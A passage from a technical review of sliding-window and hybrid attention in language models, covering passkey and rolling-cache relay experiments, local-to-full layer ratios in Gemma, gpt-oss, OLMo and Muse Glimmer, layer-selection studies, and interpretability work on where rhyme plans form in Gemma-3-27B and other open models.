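A fixed residual share is also a poor description of real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compared the predicted and measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. It measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much influence would have to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the measurement. A fixed share gave an average error of 0.60, hardly better than the 0.62 from ignoring the residual connection. Letting the share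 vary by layer cut the error to 0.09. The comparison covered influence over all positions and did not specifically test relay through windows.

A later layer can also use a signal that makes up only a small share of a vector. If few other components write to the signal's direction, the layer can pick it out and amplify it, as the feed-forward part did with the weak signal from "po" in Llama 2. Xiao's calculation tracks the size of a contribution, but a contribution only has to be large enough to distinguish one case from another. Whether trained models use weak signals this way across windows has to be tested.

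### Mistral 7B at its own window

The most direct test of the 131,000-token span produced evidence against it. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler and had the original Mistral 7B complete the phrase "The pass key is". They placed the key between 3,600 and 4,600 tokens from the end of the prompt. Mistral succeeded in all 72 trials at distances of up to 4,089 tokens and failed in all 62 trials at distances of 4,098 tokens or more.

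They then ran the same weights with the window switched off. At 8,000 tokens, the length the model was built for, Mistral found the key in every trial, including at the distances where it had just failed, so the window had caused those failures. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, Mistral produced repetitive nonsense without the window, but with the window on it still found every key that lay inside the window.

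Across all lengths, Mistral failed all 92 trials in which the key was outside the window, although every key was well within the model's theoretical reach. Many were also closer than the 6,300 tokens that Xiao's formula allows. When the key was just past the boundary, the model usually answered with a sequence like "1234567890", so it still gave a number but had lost the key's digits.

This is strong evidence against relying on relay for exact strings, but weaker evidence about relay in general. Five digits are a lot to carry through intermediate states, and a model that can normally read the key directly gets little benefit in training from copying it forward. Summarising what came before also doesn't help the model predict repetitive filler.

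### Codes that outlast their cache entries

In a less demanding test, DeLise and Cromelin gave five models a rolling cache of 512 positions and checked whether each could still identify a secret code after the code's own entry had left the cache. The models were Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Muse Glimmer 30B, which Meta released in August 2026. Glimmer normally has some full-attention layers, but they limited the cache of every layer to 512 positions.

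Each code was a single token. The researchers compared the model's scores for four candidate tokens, which the prompt did not list, and counted the trial as correct if the right one scored highest. Guessing gives 25%. They compared three conditions:

- **Rolling-KV:** the model processes the whole prompt in order and keeps only the newest 512 cache entries, without recomputing them.
- **Last Window:** the model sees only the final 512 tokens and computes their states from scratch.
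- **Full Prompt:** the model processes everything under its normal attention rules.

Under both Rolling-KV and Last Window, the model has the same recent tokens, but under Rolling-KV it computed their states while older text was still in the cache. The difference between the two conditions therefore measures what those states contain about text no longer in the cache.

In the simplest experiment, the prompt opens with "The secret code is:" followed by the code, then filler, then a question about the code. The offset is the number of positions by which the code precedes the final 512 tokens. At +1, the last step can still read the code, because the oldest entry leaves only after the new token has used it. All five models scored 100% at this offset, against an average of 24.4% for Last Window. From +2 onwards, the last step can't read the code directly. A second experiment used a longer opening,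 "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", and extended the range to +10.

| Model | Short phrase, +2 | Long phrase, +2 | Long phrase, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With the full prompt, accuracy was close to perfect throughout. The longer phrase also made it possible to test whether context was carried forward when the code did not have to be. At offset 0, the code is among the final 512 tokens but the phrase that defines it is not. Rolling-KV averaged 95.8% accuracy across the models and Last Window averaged 40.2%, so the state at the code's position had retained the fact that this token was the secret code.

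These small offsets make the task easier than it looks, because the question and the answer cue take up about ten tokens. At +5, for example, the code was still in the cache when the model began processing the question, so an early question token could copy the code and the last token could read it from there. This relay is short, and the model already had some indication of what to fetch.

The third experiment rules out this shortcut. The prompt specifies which marker the code will follow, such as "<Q3>". The marker and code appear after 32 to 1,024 filler tokens, and more filler after them pushes the code up to 256 positions past the boundary. At offsets of 32 or more, the code has left the cache before the question begins.

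With a gap shorter than the window and the code gone, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. The hardest trials combine a lost code with a gap of at least 512 tokens, so the announcement has also left the cache by the time the code appears. On these trials, Glimmer averaged 62.9%, Mistral averaged 39.9%, and the other three models were close to chance, which is 25%. Each average covers 1,200 trials, so Mistral's margin over chance is not noise. A model would score about the same as Mistral if it could determine the answer in a fifth of trials and guessed in the rest, and about the same as Glimmer if it could do so in half.

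### What the rolling-cache experiments leave open

DeLise and Cromelin measured answers, not internal states, so their evidence is behavioural. A correct answer proves that some retained state contained usable information about the code, since nothing else could have supplied it, but it doesn't identify the position, layer or heads involved. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the information was gone, because a state may contain it in a form that the model can't use for this question. Activation patching could settle both points. An experimenter could replace the retained states, one position at a time, with states from a run with a different code and see which replacements change the answer.

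Mistral and Glimmer, the two models that did best, were designed with sliding windows, while the Qwen and Llama models in the test use full attention. DeLise and Cromelin hypothesize that training with windows teaches a model to pass information forward. The comparison can't establish this, because Glimmer is 60 times the size of the smallest Qwen model, and the five models also differ in training data and numerical precision. Mistral and Llama make the fairest comparison because they are close in size, but they are only one pair, and their training differs too.

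The test is also confounded, because imposing a rolling cache on a model trained with full attention disturbs it in ways unrelated to relay, partly by removing its attention sinks. In *SWAA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) imposed a 2,000-token window on every layer of Qwen3-4B, and its accuracy on questions about long chat histories fell from 73.0% to 3.2%. Keeping the first ten tokens readable raised it to 16.0%, though the model still had no direct access to the distant text. The weak results for Qwen2.5 and Llama may therefore be partly due to this disturbance. All five models could still read the code directly at +1, but this doesn't rule the disturbance out, because the first tokens had left the cache only a few steps earlier. Training matched models with and without a rolling cache, as DeLise and Cromelin propose, would separate the effect of the disturbance from a failure to relay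 information.

The experiments only partly answer Xiao. They show that usable information can survive beyond the window, but Xiao's formula already allows for a reach of one and a half to two windows. At the largest offset, the code was 767 tokens from the end of the prompt, which is almost exactly 1.5 windows. Mistral's maximum reach with a 512-position cache is over 16,000 tokens, so nearly all of the disputed range remains untested.

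The announcement had further to travel than the code. In the most distant setting, it was about 1,800 tokens, or 3.5 windows, from the end, which is past Xiao's limit. But the average for the region doesn't show how well Glimmer did at that distance, and the model may not have needed the announcement. The sample prompt contains one marked code and no decoys, so a model could score well by favouring the one odd token it had seen. Accuracy in Qwen and Llama fell once the gap reached a full window, even with the code still in the cache, which suggests that the announcement helped them. A version with several marked codes would test whether the models that succeeded also need the announcement.

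Results for Llama 3.1 8B in another test also fit a range of a few windows. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) gave the model a window of 512 positions, including four sinks, and ran three needle tests in which it had to write out the answer. Accuracy was 100% on texts of about 500 tokens, 69% to 90% at 1,000, 34% to 65% at 2,000 and 19% to 23% at 4,000. If the needles were spread evenly, only about 50%, 25% and 12% would be inside the window at the three longer lengths, so the model recovered some from outside it. The scores match those of a model that finds every needle within roughly 700 to 1,300 tokens (1.3 to 2.6 windows) and none beyond.

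The sharp cut-off in Mistral at 4,096 tokens is still the odd result, since the same family of models relayed a code past a 512-position cache. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. A single-token code only has to outscore three alternatives, whereas each digit of a passkey has to outscore the whole vocabulary, so a faint trace of the answer is enough for the code task but not for the passkey task. The models also differed in tuning and window size, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

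## Models that alternate sliding-window and full-attention layers

Jiang and colleagues built Mistral 7B entirely from local layers, so information from beyond one window could reach a position only by being passed through successive layers. Newer models with sliding windows usually have a full-attention layer after every few local ones, which lets any position attend directly to distant text at several depths.

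Models replace some full-attention layers with sliding-window layers mainly to save memory. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the key-value cache of a 2-billion-parameter model adds 60% to its memory use at 32,000 tokens if every layer uses full attention. Mixing in sliding-window layers with a 1,024-token window reduces that increase to less than 15%.

### Windows and ratios in current models

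Gemma 2 has one local layer per full layer and a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 repeats a pattern of five local layers and one full layer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 keeps the five-to-one ratio in every size except the smallest, E2B, which has four local layers per full layer. Google DeepMind's model card lists windows of 512 tokens for the two smallest Gemma 4 models and 1,024 for the other three. The last layer in every Gemma 4 model uses full attention.

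OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate between full-attention layers and layers with a window of only 128 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each head also has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax, so its attention weights can add up to less than 1. When no token in the window is relevant, the head can give them all little weight without using an attention sink. This helps in local layers because the first token, the usual sink, soon falls outside the window.

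The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) use a 4,096-token sliding window in three of every four layers. Muse Glimmer uses the same ratio with a 2,048-token window and repeats the four-layer pattern 13 times, for 52 layers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

All these models begin with local layers. If the first n layers are local and have a window of w tokens, together they can reach back n(w − 1) tokens, as in any stack of sliding-window layers.

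| Model | Window | Local layers per full layer | Reach before the first full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 128 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 512 | 4 | 2,044 |
| Gemma 3, larger Gemma 4 models | 1,024 | 5 | 5,115 |
| Muse Glimmer | 2,048 | 3 | 6,141 |
| OLMo 3 | 4,096 | 3 | 12,285 |

The pattern is common but not dominant. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 27 entries that mix local and full layers among the 101 in an online gallery of model designs. Some of these entries belong to the same model family, and Gemma, gpt-oss and OLMo account for 11 of the 27.

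Another 15 entries combine attention with recurrent or linear-attention layers, which update a fixed-size memory at each token. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, for example, as having three such layers for every full-attention layer. These layers have no window, so the state at any position can depend on the whole text from the first layer on, and the limits in the table don't apply.

### An instruction 50,000 tokens back

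Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 30 layers. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, counts 25 local layers and five full-attention layers, which puts the full-attention layers at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. Suppose an agent built on this model was told 50,000 tokens ago never to delete customer files, and is now choosing its next command.

In layers 1 to 5, the state at the current position can depend only on tokens at most 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 positions back. A probe could find the instruction in these layers only if text within that range repeats or reflects it, for example because the agent recently wrote that it was skipping a customer's folder.

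In layer 6, a head can attend directly to the instruction's tokens and copy from them in one step. With only sliding-window layers, the model would need 49 layers to reach the instruction.

Layer 7 is local again, so its heads can read only the latest 1,024 positions. But the residual stream at the current position already contains whatever layer 6 added. The feed-forward part of layer 7 can process that information, and the heads can use it in their queries, perhaps to look for customer file names in the recent text. The heads can also read what layer 6 added at other recent positions. A local layer can therefore use information about a very old instruction, as long as an earlier full layer has brought that information to a position inside the window.

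The window limits which positions a layer can read from, but not what its states can represent. If a probe finds the instruction at layer 9, and the instruction can't be inferred from nearer text, then layer 6 must have read it. The probe doesn't show that layer 9 reads from distant positions. The same caution applies to probes of gpt-oss, where every second layer is local.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, have a notation that makes this precise. They write *I*(*t*, *ℓ*) for the set of input positions whose information is still available in the state at position *t* after layer *ℓ*. At the start, the set contains only *t*. If head *i* retrieves the position *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) that gets its highest score, the next layer's set satisfies

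$$I(t,\ell+1) \;\subseteq\; I(t,\ell)\,\cup\,\bigcup_i I\big(s_i(t),\ell\big)$$

In a local layer, *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) must lie inside the window, but the set that comes with it can include positions far outside. Because of the first term on the right, a layer can also keep what the state already had.

The state is a vector of fixed width. They also prove that the number of parameters needed to pack tokens into it and recover them grows exponentially with the number of tokens. A single state can't hold everything in a 50,000-token text in usable form, even though a full-attention layer gives it access to all of that text. This is one reason the model may need to fetch information from the text again in layers 12 to 30.

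Local layers in three Gemma 4 models attended to different tokens when the window's contents changed. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports an experiment with prompts that place an image between some initial text and a question. In the standard setting, the image takes up about 1,080 tokens, so the question's tokens can't reach the initial text in the local layers. The image received 51% to 60% of their attention in those layers. Shrinking the image to 261 tokens brought the whole prompt inside the window. The weight on the strongest image token fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value, and attention spread over the initial text. The experiment measured only attention weights, so it doesn't establish whether the models' answers depended on the change.

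### How many long reads fit into one forward pass

Some tasks need several lookups in a row. The agent might be told to handle files as the contract requires, the contract might name a policy, and the policy might refer to a list of protected folders. The agent can't look for the policy until it has found the policy's name in the contract.

In the 30-layer model, a single forward pass can make at most five long reads in sequence, because information moves through each layer once and only five layers can read beyond the window. Reads at earlier positions don't raise this limit, because their results also have to move up through the same layers. The fifth read takes place in layer 30, the last layer, so it can affect the next token but cannot guide any further reads in that pass. By the same count, the limit is eight for Gemma 4 12B, ten for Gemma 4 31B and 13 for Muse Glimmer.

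A model can look up far more than five separate facts in one pass, because each full-attention layer has many heads working in parallel. Each generated token also starts a new pass with five more long reads, so an agent that writes down the name of a policy before looking for it can carry out a chain of lookups of any length.

Reading at many positions in parallel can also shorten a chain within one pass. Yu, Bao and their co-authors prove this kind of advantage for the task of finding the two most opposed vectors in a list. The number of parameters a one-layer transformer needs for this task grows exponentially with the length of the list. Two layers with one head each avoid that growth, because each token finds its best partner in the first layer and the second layer picks the best pair.

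The same idea applies to a list of links in which each entry points to an earlier one. In layer 6, the model could copy the link at each entry's target into that entry, which would then store where two links lead. In layer 12, the same step could give each entry the result of following four links, and the number could double with each further full-attention layer. Five such layers would be enough to follow a chain of about 30 links. The architecture permits this, but a trained model may not have learned to do it.

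Results on GraphWalks, a test in which a model follows links through a graph listed in its prompt, suggest that the number of full-attention layers is not the main constraint. In Google DeepMind's tests without written reasoning, Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 72.6 with five full-attention layers, and Gemma 4 12B scored 71.0 with eight. E2B and E4B both have seven, but scored 4.1 and 50.9. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of full-attention layers. Difficulty finding the right link may also limit models more than a lack of layers. Qwen3-8B has full attention in all 36 layers, yet it still got most single steps wrong in a 32,000-token list of links.

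A few long-range connections are enough for information to reach any position. *Stochastic Attention* (Jin and Sui, 2026) compares ordinary windows with windows over a randomly shuffled text, which link each position to scattered distant ones. The number of positions that can influence a state grows in proportion to depth with ordinary windows, and exponentially with shuffled ones. In models with 360 million parameters trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, shuffled windows alone gave a perplexity of 75.8, ordinary windows 57.1, and the two combined 52.0, close to the 51.3 of full attention. Access to distant text therefore did not make up for the loss of detailed access to nearby text, which fits the preference for models with mostly local layers.

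### Why wider windows can weaken long-range retrieval

A full-attention layer lets the model attend to distant tokens, but the model still has to learn to do so. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) found in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* that a wide sliding window can interfere with this learning.

Most of their experiments used SWAX, a design that alternates sliding-window layers with xLSTM layers. An xLSTM layer is recurrent, with a fixed-size memory that in principle covers the whole text. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 16,000 tokens, with windows of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, then ran needle tests on texts of up to 131,000 tokens.

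The model with the narrowest window did best. Averaged over all lengths and needle tests, it found about 34% of the needles, while the model with the 2,048-token window found about 18%. On the simplest needle test at 131,000 tokens, models with narrow windows found around 30%, while the model with the widest window found almost none.

Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to what the models had to learn. Most of the information that helps predict the next token lies within the last 2,048 tokens. A model with a wide window can get it through precise local attention, so its recurrent layers get little training in retrieval. A model with a 128-token window has to use those layers much more often.

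To test the explanation, they trained a model whose window switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens, with one choice per batch, and stayed at 2,048 for the last tenth of training. At test time, it had the same 2,048-token window as the model that had done worst. Its needle scores were similar to those of the 128-token model, and it averaged 40.8 on short tasks, against 40.9 for the model always trained at 2,048 tokens and 39.8 for the one always trained at 128. So the poor retrieval came from always training with a wide window, not from having one at test time. Models with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

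When they replaced the recurrent layers with full attention, which gives the same kind of design as gpt-oss, wider training windows again lowered needle accuracy on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. This result is more relevant to current local-global models, but it rests on fewer experiments. On more realistic long-text tasks, all the SWAX models scored poorly, and narrow windows had no consistent advantage.

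Selecting the window by perplexity would have led to the opposite choice. Among the fixed-window SWAX models, the one with the 2,048-token window had the lowest perplexity (2.523) and the one with the 128-token window had the highest (2.551).

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found that the best window size depends on whether the model is trained further on long texts. They trained local-global models with up to 1 billion parameters on 4,000-token texts. When they tested these models directly on longer texts, the ones with narrow windows did better. When they first continued training on 32,000-token texts, models did better if their windows were widened for that stage. They describe the narrow-window models as stuck in patterns learned from short texts.

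This doesn't fully explain the difference from the results of Cabannes and colleagues, whose local-global models did better with narrow windows even within their training length. Those models were trained on 16,000-token texts from the start, with no separate short-text stage in which to form such habits. Together, the two studies suggest that a wide window does most harm early in training, though neither tested this directly.

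### Position encoding in local and full layers

Designers often handle position differently in the two kinds of layer. Gemma 3 rotates queries and keys much more slowly in its full layers than in its local ones. In Gemma 4, the full layers rotate only a quarter of the pairs of numbers in each query and key. The remaining pairs match by content alone, regardless of distance. Muse Glimmer has no position encoding in its full layers.

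A full-attention layer without position encoding still has some information about word order, because the local layers below it encode position and their results are in the states it compares. So the local layers can link "never" to "delete", and the full layer can attend to that instruction at any distance.

Liu and colleagues tested this arrangement with three local layers per full layer and a 128-token window. Removing position encoding from the full layers improved results on long-text tasks, both within the training length and beyond it. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length further improved results on longer texts. The factor offsets the dilution of attention as texts get longer.

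When each layer mixed heads with and without position encoding, models usually did best with three position-encoded heads for every one without. A larger share of heads without it made the models worse on texts longer than the training length, so removing position encoding everywhere would not improve them further. Liu and colleagues conclude that a minority of heads without position encoding roughly locates relevant text, while the position-encoded majority reduces noise.

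This is relevant to the search for retrieval heads, which in OLMo-2-7B depended on the slowest-rotating numbers in their queries and keys. The full layers of Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer are designed with the extreme case, numbers that don't rotate at all, while retrieval heads in older models had to rely on the slowest-rotating numbers available.

### Which layers need full attention

Researchers have also converted full-attention models into hybrids and measured which layers need full attention to preserve performance. In *SWAA*, Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. While the model read a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, the converted layers attended only to the latest 2,048 tokens and the first ten. While it wrote its answer, every layer used full attention. They tested it on 500 questions about long chat histories.

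Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, used the same setup to look for the best layers to leave full. An automated research system designed and ran their experiments. It made all layers local and then switched one layer at a time back to full attention, giving each layer *ℓ* the score

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathcal{L}(\text{layer } \ell \text{ local}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{layer } \ell \text{ full})$$

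where 𝓛 is the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answer's tokens. A high score means that full attention in that layer makes the correct answer more probable. After 64 calibration texts, it left the nine highest-scoring layers full.

| Layers left full while reading the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0% |
| The 18 odd-numbered layers | 65.0% |
| Nine layers with the highest scores | 64.6% |
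| Nine evenly spaced layers | 54.2% |
| Nine layers chosen by attention pattern | 38.2% |
| None | 38.2% |
| The 18 even-numbered layers | 36.0% |

Counting from 0, the nine selected layers were 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34. Keeping full attention in these layers worked about as well as keeping it in 18 odd-numbered layers. Keeping it in all 18 even-numbered layers was no better than keeping it in none, so in this model it matters far more which layers have full attention than how many do. The two studies support each other here, since the four most consistently important layers (9, 13, 15 and 21) are all odd-numbered.

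The figure for evenly spaced layers comes from Yu and colleagues. Tang and colleagues list those layers as 0, 4, 8 and so on, which is hard to reconcile with the poor result for all even-numbered layers. They probably meant layers 1, 5, 9 and so on, for which Yu and colleagues report 53.2%.

To check whether their scores reflect a need for distant text or a general sensitivity to changes, Tang and colleagues repeated the scoring on 1,500-token prompts. The ranking was very different, and the scores were about 86 times smaller. But a prompt of that length fits inside the window, where local and full attention are the same calculation, so the second ranking is mostly rounding error. Its difference from the first is therefore weak evidence about what the scores measure, and the accuracy of the selected layers is better evidence.

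These experiments restricted attention only while the model processed the prompt. Every layer could read the whole prompt while the model wrote its answer, yet with no full layers during prompt processing, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 38.2%. The model evidently depends on information that positions in the prompt gathered from elsewhere before it started to answer. The query-focused heads probably gather some of this information, since they locate the relevant passage while the model processes the question. Part of the loss probably occurs because windows disrupt a model trained with full attention, since keeping the first 100 tokens readable instead of the first ten raised accuracy to 50.0%.

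Layer rankings depend heavily on the method used. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) compares 11 methods for ranking the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Seven methods rank the first layer highest, while the paper's recommended method ranks it 26th.

A small attention weight doesn't prove that a layer can do without the text. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) argues for narrowing the window towards the top of the stack, because later positions give very early tokens little weight, apart from the sinks. Lower layers have also already carried the early content forward, so upper layers have less need to fetch it. But the nine layers that Tang and colleagues selected include layer 34, the second to last, and choosing nine by attention pattern did no better than choosing none. Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 also keep full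 attention in the last layer.

A model trained with windows from the start may divide work among its layers differently. Any layer in Qwen3-4B could have learned to read far back, but only every sixth layer in Gemma could. Google DeepMind's ablations for Gemma 3 varied the ratio of local to full layers and the window size across whole models. Perplexity, the measure they used, hardly changed even with seven local layers per full one. Given the SWAX results, that is weak evidence about retrieval. The Gemma 4 report has no tests that restrict individual full layers.

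The ratio and the window alone don't determine how well Gemma retrieves. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, Gemma 3 27B fell from 91.1% at 32,000 tokens to 66.0% at 128,000. Gemma 4 31B, with the same ratio and window, went from 96.8% to 96.4%. Raschka suspects that training data and methods explain much of the general improvement between the two generations, and notes that no published ablation separates the causes.

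A direct test for the agent with the 50,000-token-old instruction would limit one full-attention layer at a time to the latest 1,024 tokens and check whether the model still follows it. Limiting pairs of these layers as well would catch cases where one layer can compensate when another is limited.

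## Where a rhyme is planned in Gemma-3-27B and other models

The first line of a rhyming couplet sets the sound that the second line must end on, usually about eight tokens before the model reaches that ending. An experimenter can change this sound while leaving almost everything else the same. This makes couplets convenient for looking for a planning site, which is a layer and position whose state causes the model to produce a particular output later.

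The best-known result comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced this line, they trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from 30 million features, units that are inactive on most text and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second.

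Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line on "habit" and changed the preceding words from "like a starving" to "a powerful". In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time. This affected the ending only when they did it at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

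Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the second network missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, and later studies used open models instead.

### Probing for the coming rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They then trained a linear probe for every layer at several positions to predict the last word of the model's line, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing.

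In an initial test on ordinary text, the same kind of probe predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the final word was just as far from the newline, but probes at the newline did much better.

In the larger models, probes at the newline also did better than probes one position later, at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest models. The newline therefore has some special role, because probes at later positions should do at least as well if information about the rhyme simply accumulated along the text.

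That role isn't necessarily planning, because a newline that attends strongly to the rhyme word will encode the word's sound whether or not later computation uses it.

### Patching the rhyme word and the newline

To test for use, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. Each prompt also gives the first three words of the second line, which are the same in both prompts of a pair. For example, one prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and starts the second with "and hoped that".

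They ran the "fear" version, saved the state at one layer and position, and inserted it at the same place in the "fright" run. The patch counted as a success if the model then ended on a rhyme for "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They sampled 20 endings for each pair, so the success rate for each layer and position is based on 100 endings.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word works well in the early layers, because replacing a word's state near the bottom of the network is almost the same as replacing the word. The effect drops sharply around layer 30. Patching the newline becomes effective at about the same depth, and its success rate peaks at 0.63 in layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78).

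Patching the rhyme word at a given layer can affect only what higher layers read from that word. By layer 33, little of what they read there affects how the line ends, while patching the newline usually changes the ending. Ma and Rui call this shift from the rhyme word to the newline a handoff.

No other model they tested shows it. The table gives the success rates when they patched one position in all layers at once.

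| Model | Rhyme word | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten remaining models, newline patching succeeded between 0% and 7% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the state at the newline, but replacing that state has almost no effect on the ending. These models get the rhyme from the first line's rhyme word while they write the second line.

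The success rate at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 for one prompt pair to 0.90 for another, and an interval computed by resampling only five pairs is unreliable. The contrast between models is better supported, because Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering, using ten rhyme sounds and 100 first lines for each. Steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but the rate did not exceed noise level in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

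Patching in a vector of zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme. Ma and Rui ran these controls at the rhyme word but not at the newline. The head experiments described next include controls at the newline.

### Five heads that bring the rhyme to the newline

In Gemma, the newline is two positions after the rhyme word because the comma between them is a separate token. To find the heads that carry the rhyme to the newline, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one head at a time at the newline, in layers 27 to 45. These replacements had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by their attention weight from the newline to the rhyme word and replaced the outputs of the top heads together.

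The top three heads put 95% to 99% of their attention weight on the rhyme word, but replacing all three had almost no effect. Replacing the top five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time, and testing heads one at a time would have missed all five.

The researchers then used path patching, which isolates one route through the network and takes two runs:

1. The model reads the original prompt with a new state at the rhyme word only. The experimenter saves what each chosen head writes at the newline.
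2. The model reads the original prompt again, with the original state at the rhyme word. The experimenter inserts only the saved head outputs at the newline.

Any change in the ending must then have come from information that those heads carried from the rhyme word to the newline. With the top five heads (14, 15 and 29 in layer 28, and 4 and 5 in layer 30), the ending switched to the other rhyme 57% of the time. Ma and Rui got 63% by replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer, so the five heads reached 90% of that rate.

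The 90% is the highest result from a sweep over different numbers of heads. Sets of five to nine heads gave between 44% and 57%, or about 70% to 90% of the reference, and the top 15 heads gave only 32%. With so few prompt pairs, the interval for the recovered share extends past 100%. But random sets of heads and a control set based on the comma never produced the other rhyme, and neither did replacing feed-forward outputs at the newline. This is good evidence that a handful of heads moves the rhyme, but the exact number of heads and their share are uncertain.

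### Which of these layers are local

Every sixth layer in Gemma 3 uses full attention, so the full layers are 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and so on, counting from one. Ma and Rui appear to count from zero, since they give an example of a patch at layer 0, and this makes the full layers 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 and 35. By that count, layers 28 and 30 are local, with full layer 29 between them, and layer 33, where newline patching peaks, is also local. If their layer 0 instead refers to the state before the first layer, layer 30 is a full layer, while layers 28 and 33 are still local.

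Gemma 3's local attention doesn't limit which earlier tokens the heads can attend to in a couplet, because the prompt and both lines total only a few dozen tokens and the window is 1,024. Qwen3 and Llama 3 use full attention throughout. Attention range therefore can't explain why Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme information to the newline while the other models leave it at the rhyme word.

Training with windows might still lead a model to store information at intermediate positions, as DeLise and Cromelin suggested for their rolling-cache results. But Gemma-3-12B also has mostly local layers, and newline patching never worked in it, so local layers are at most part of the explanation. Scale or some other aspect of training must matter too.

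The limited range of local attention would matter if a plan had to be used beyond the attention window. Gemma-3-27B has only five full-attention layers above layer 33, whether layers are numbered from 0 or 1, so a token beyond the window could attend directly to a plan stored at layer 33 only in those five layers. Couplets are too short to test this.

### A second route around the newline

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the model's state at one position over 85 first lines. They then subtracted one average from another, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the resulting vector at that position only. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This second group therefore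 found the same exception as the first group, and one more.

They also tested whether Gemma 3 27B needs the newline by blocking attention to it. The model still rhymed well, as it did when they blocked attention to the rhyme word instead. It failed only when they blocked both. (The block must have applied only to positions in the second line, since otherwise the newline could not have received the rhyme from the word before it.) So replacing the state at the newline is usually enough to change the ending, but the model can rhyme without reading the newline. "Handoff" describes the main route in an undisturbed run but overstates how much the model depends on that route.

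In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the second line. One head in layer 30 and one in layer 31 attend to both the rhyme word and the newline from every position in the second line. Gemma 2 alternates local and full attention layers, so one of these heads uses local attention and the other uses full attention.

After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally continues towards "every trick". Steering at the newline towards words like "rain" makes "sun and rain" more likely. The researchers compared the first words of the two endings by subtracting the model's internal score for "every" from its score for "sun". Steering raised this difference from −2.6 to 5.48. When they left the newline alone and gave only these two heads the outputs they have under steering, the difference rose to 4.61, an increase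 89% as large. In three other couplets, this share was between 59% and 93%.

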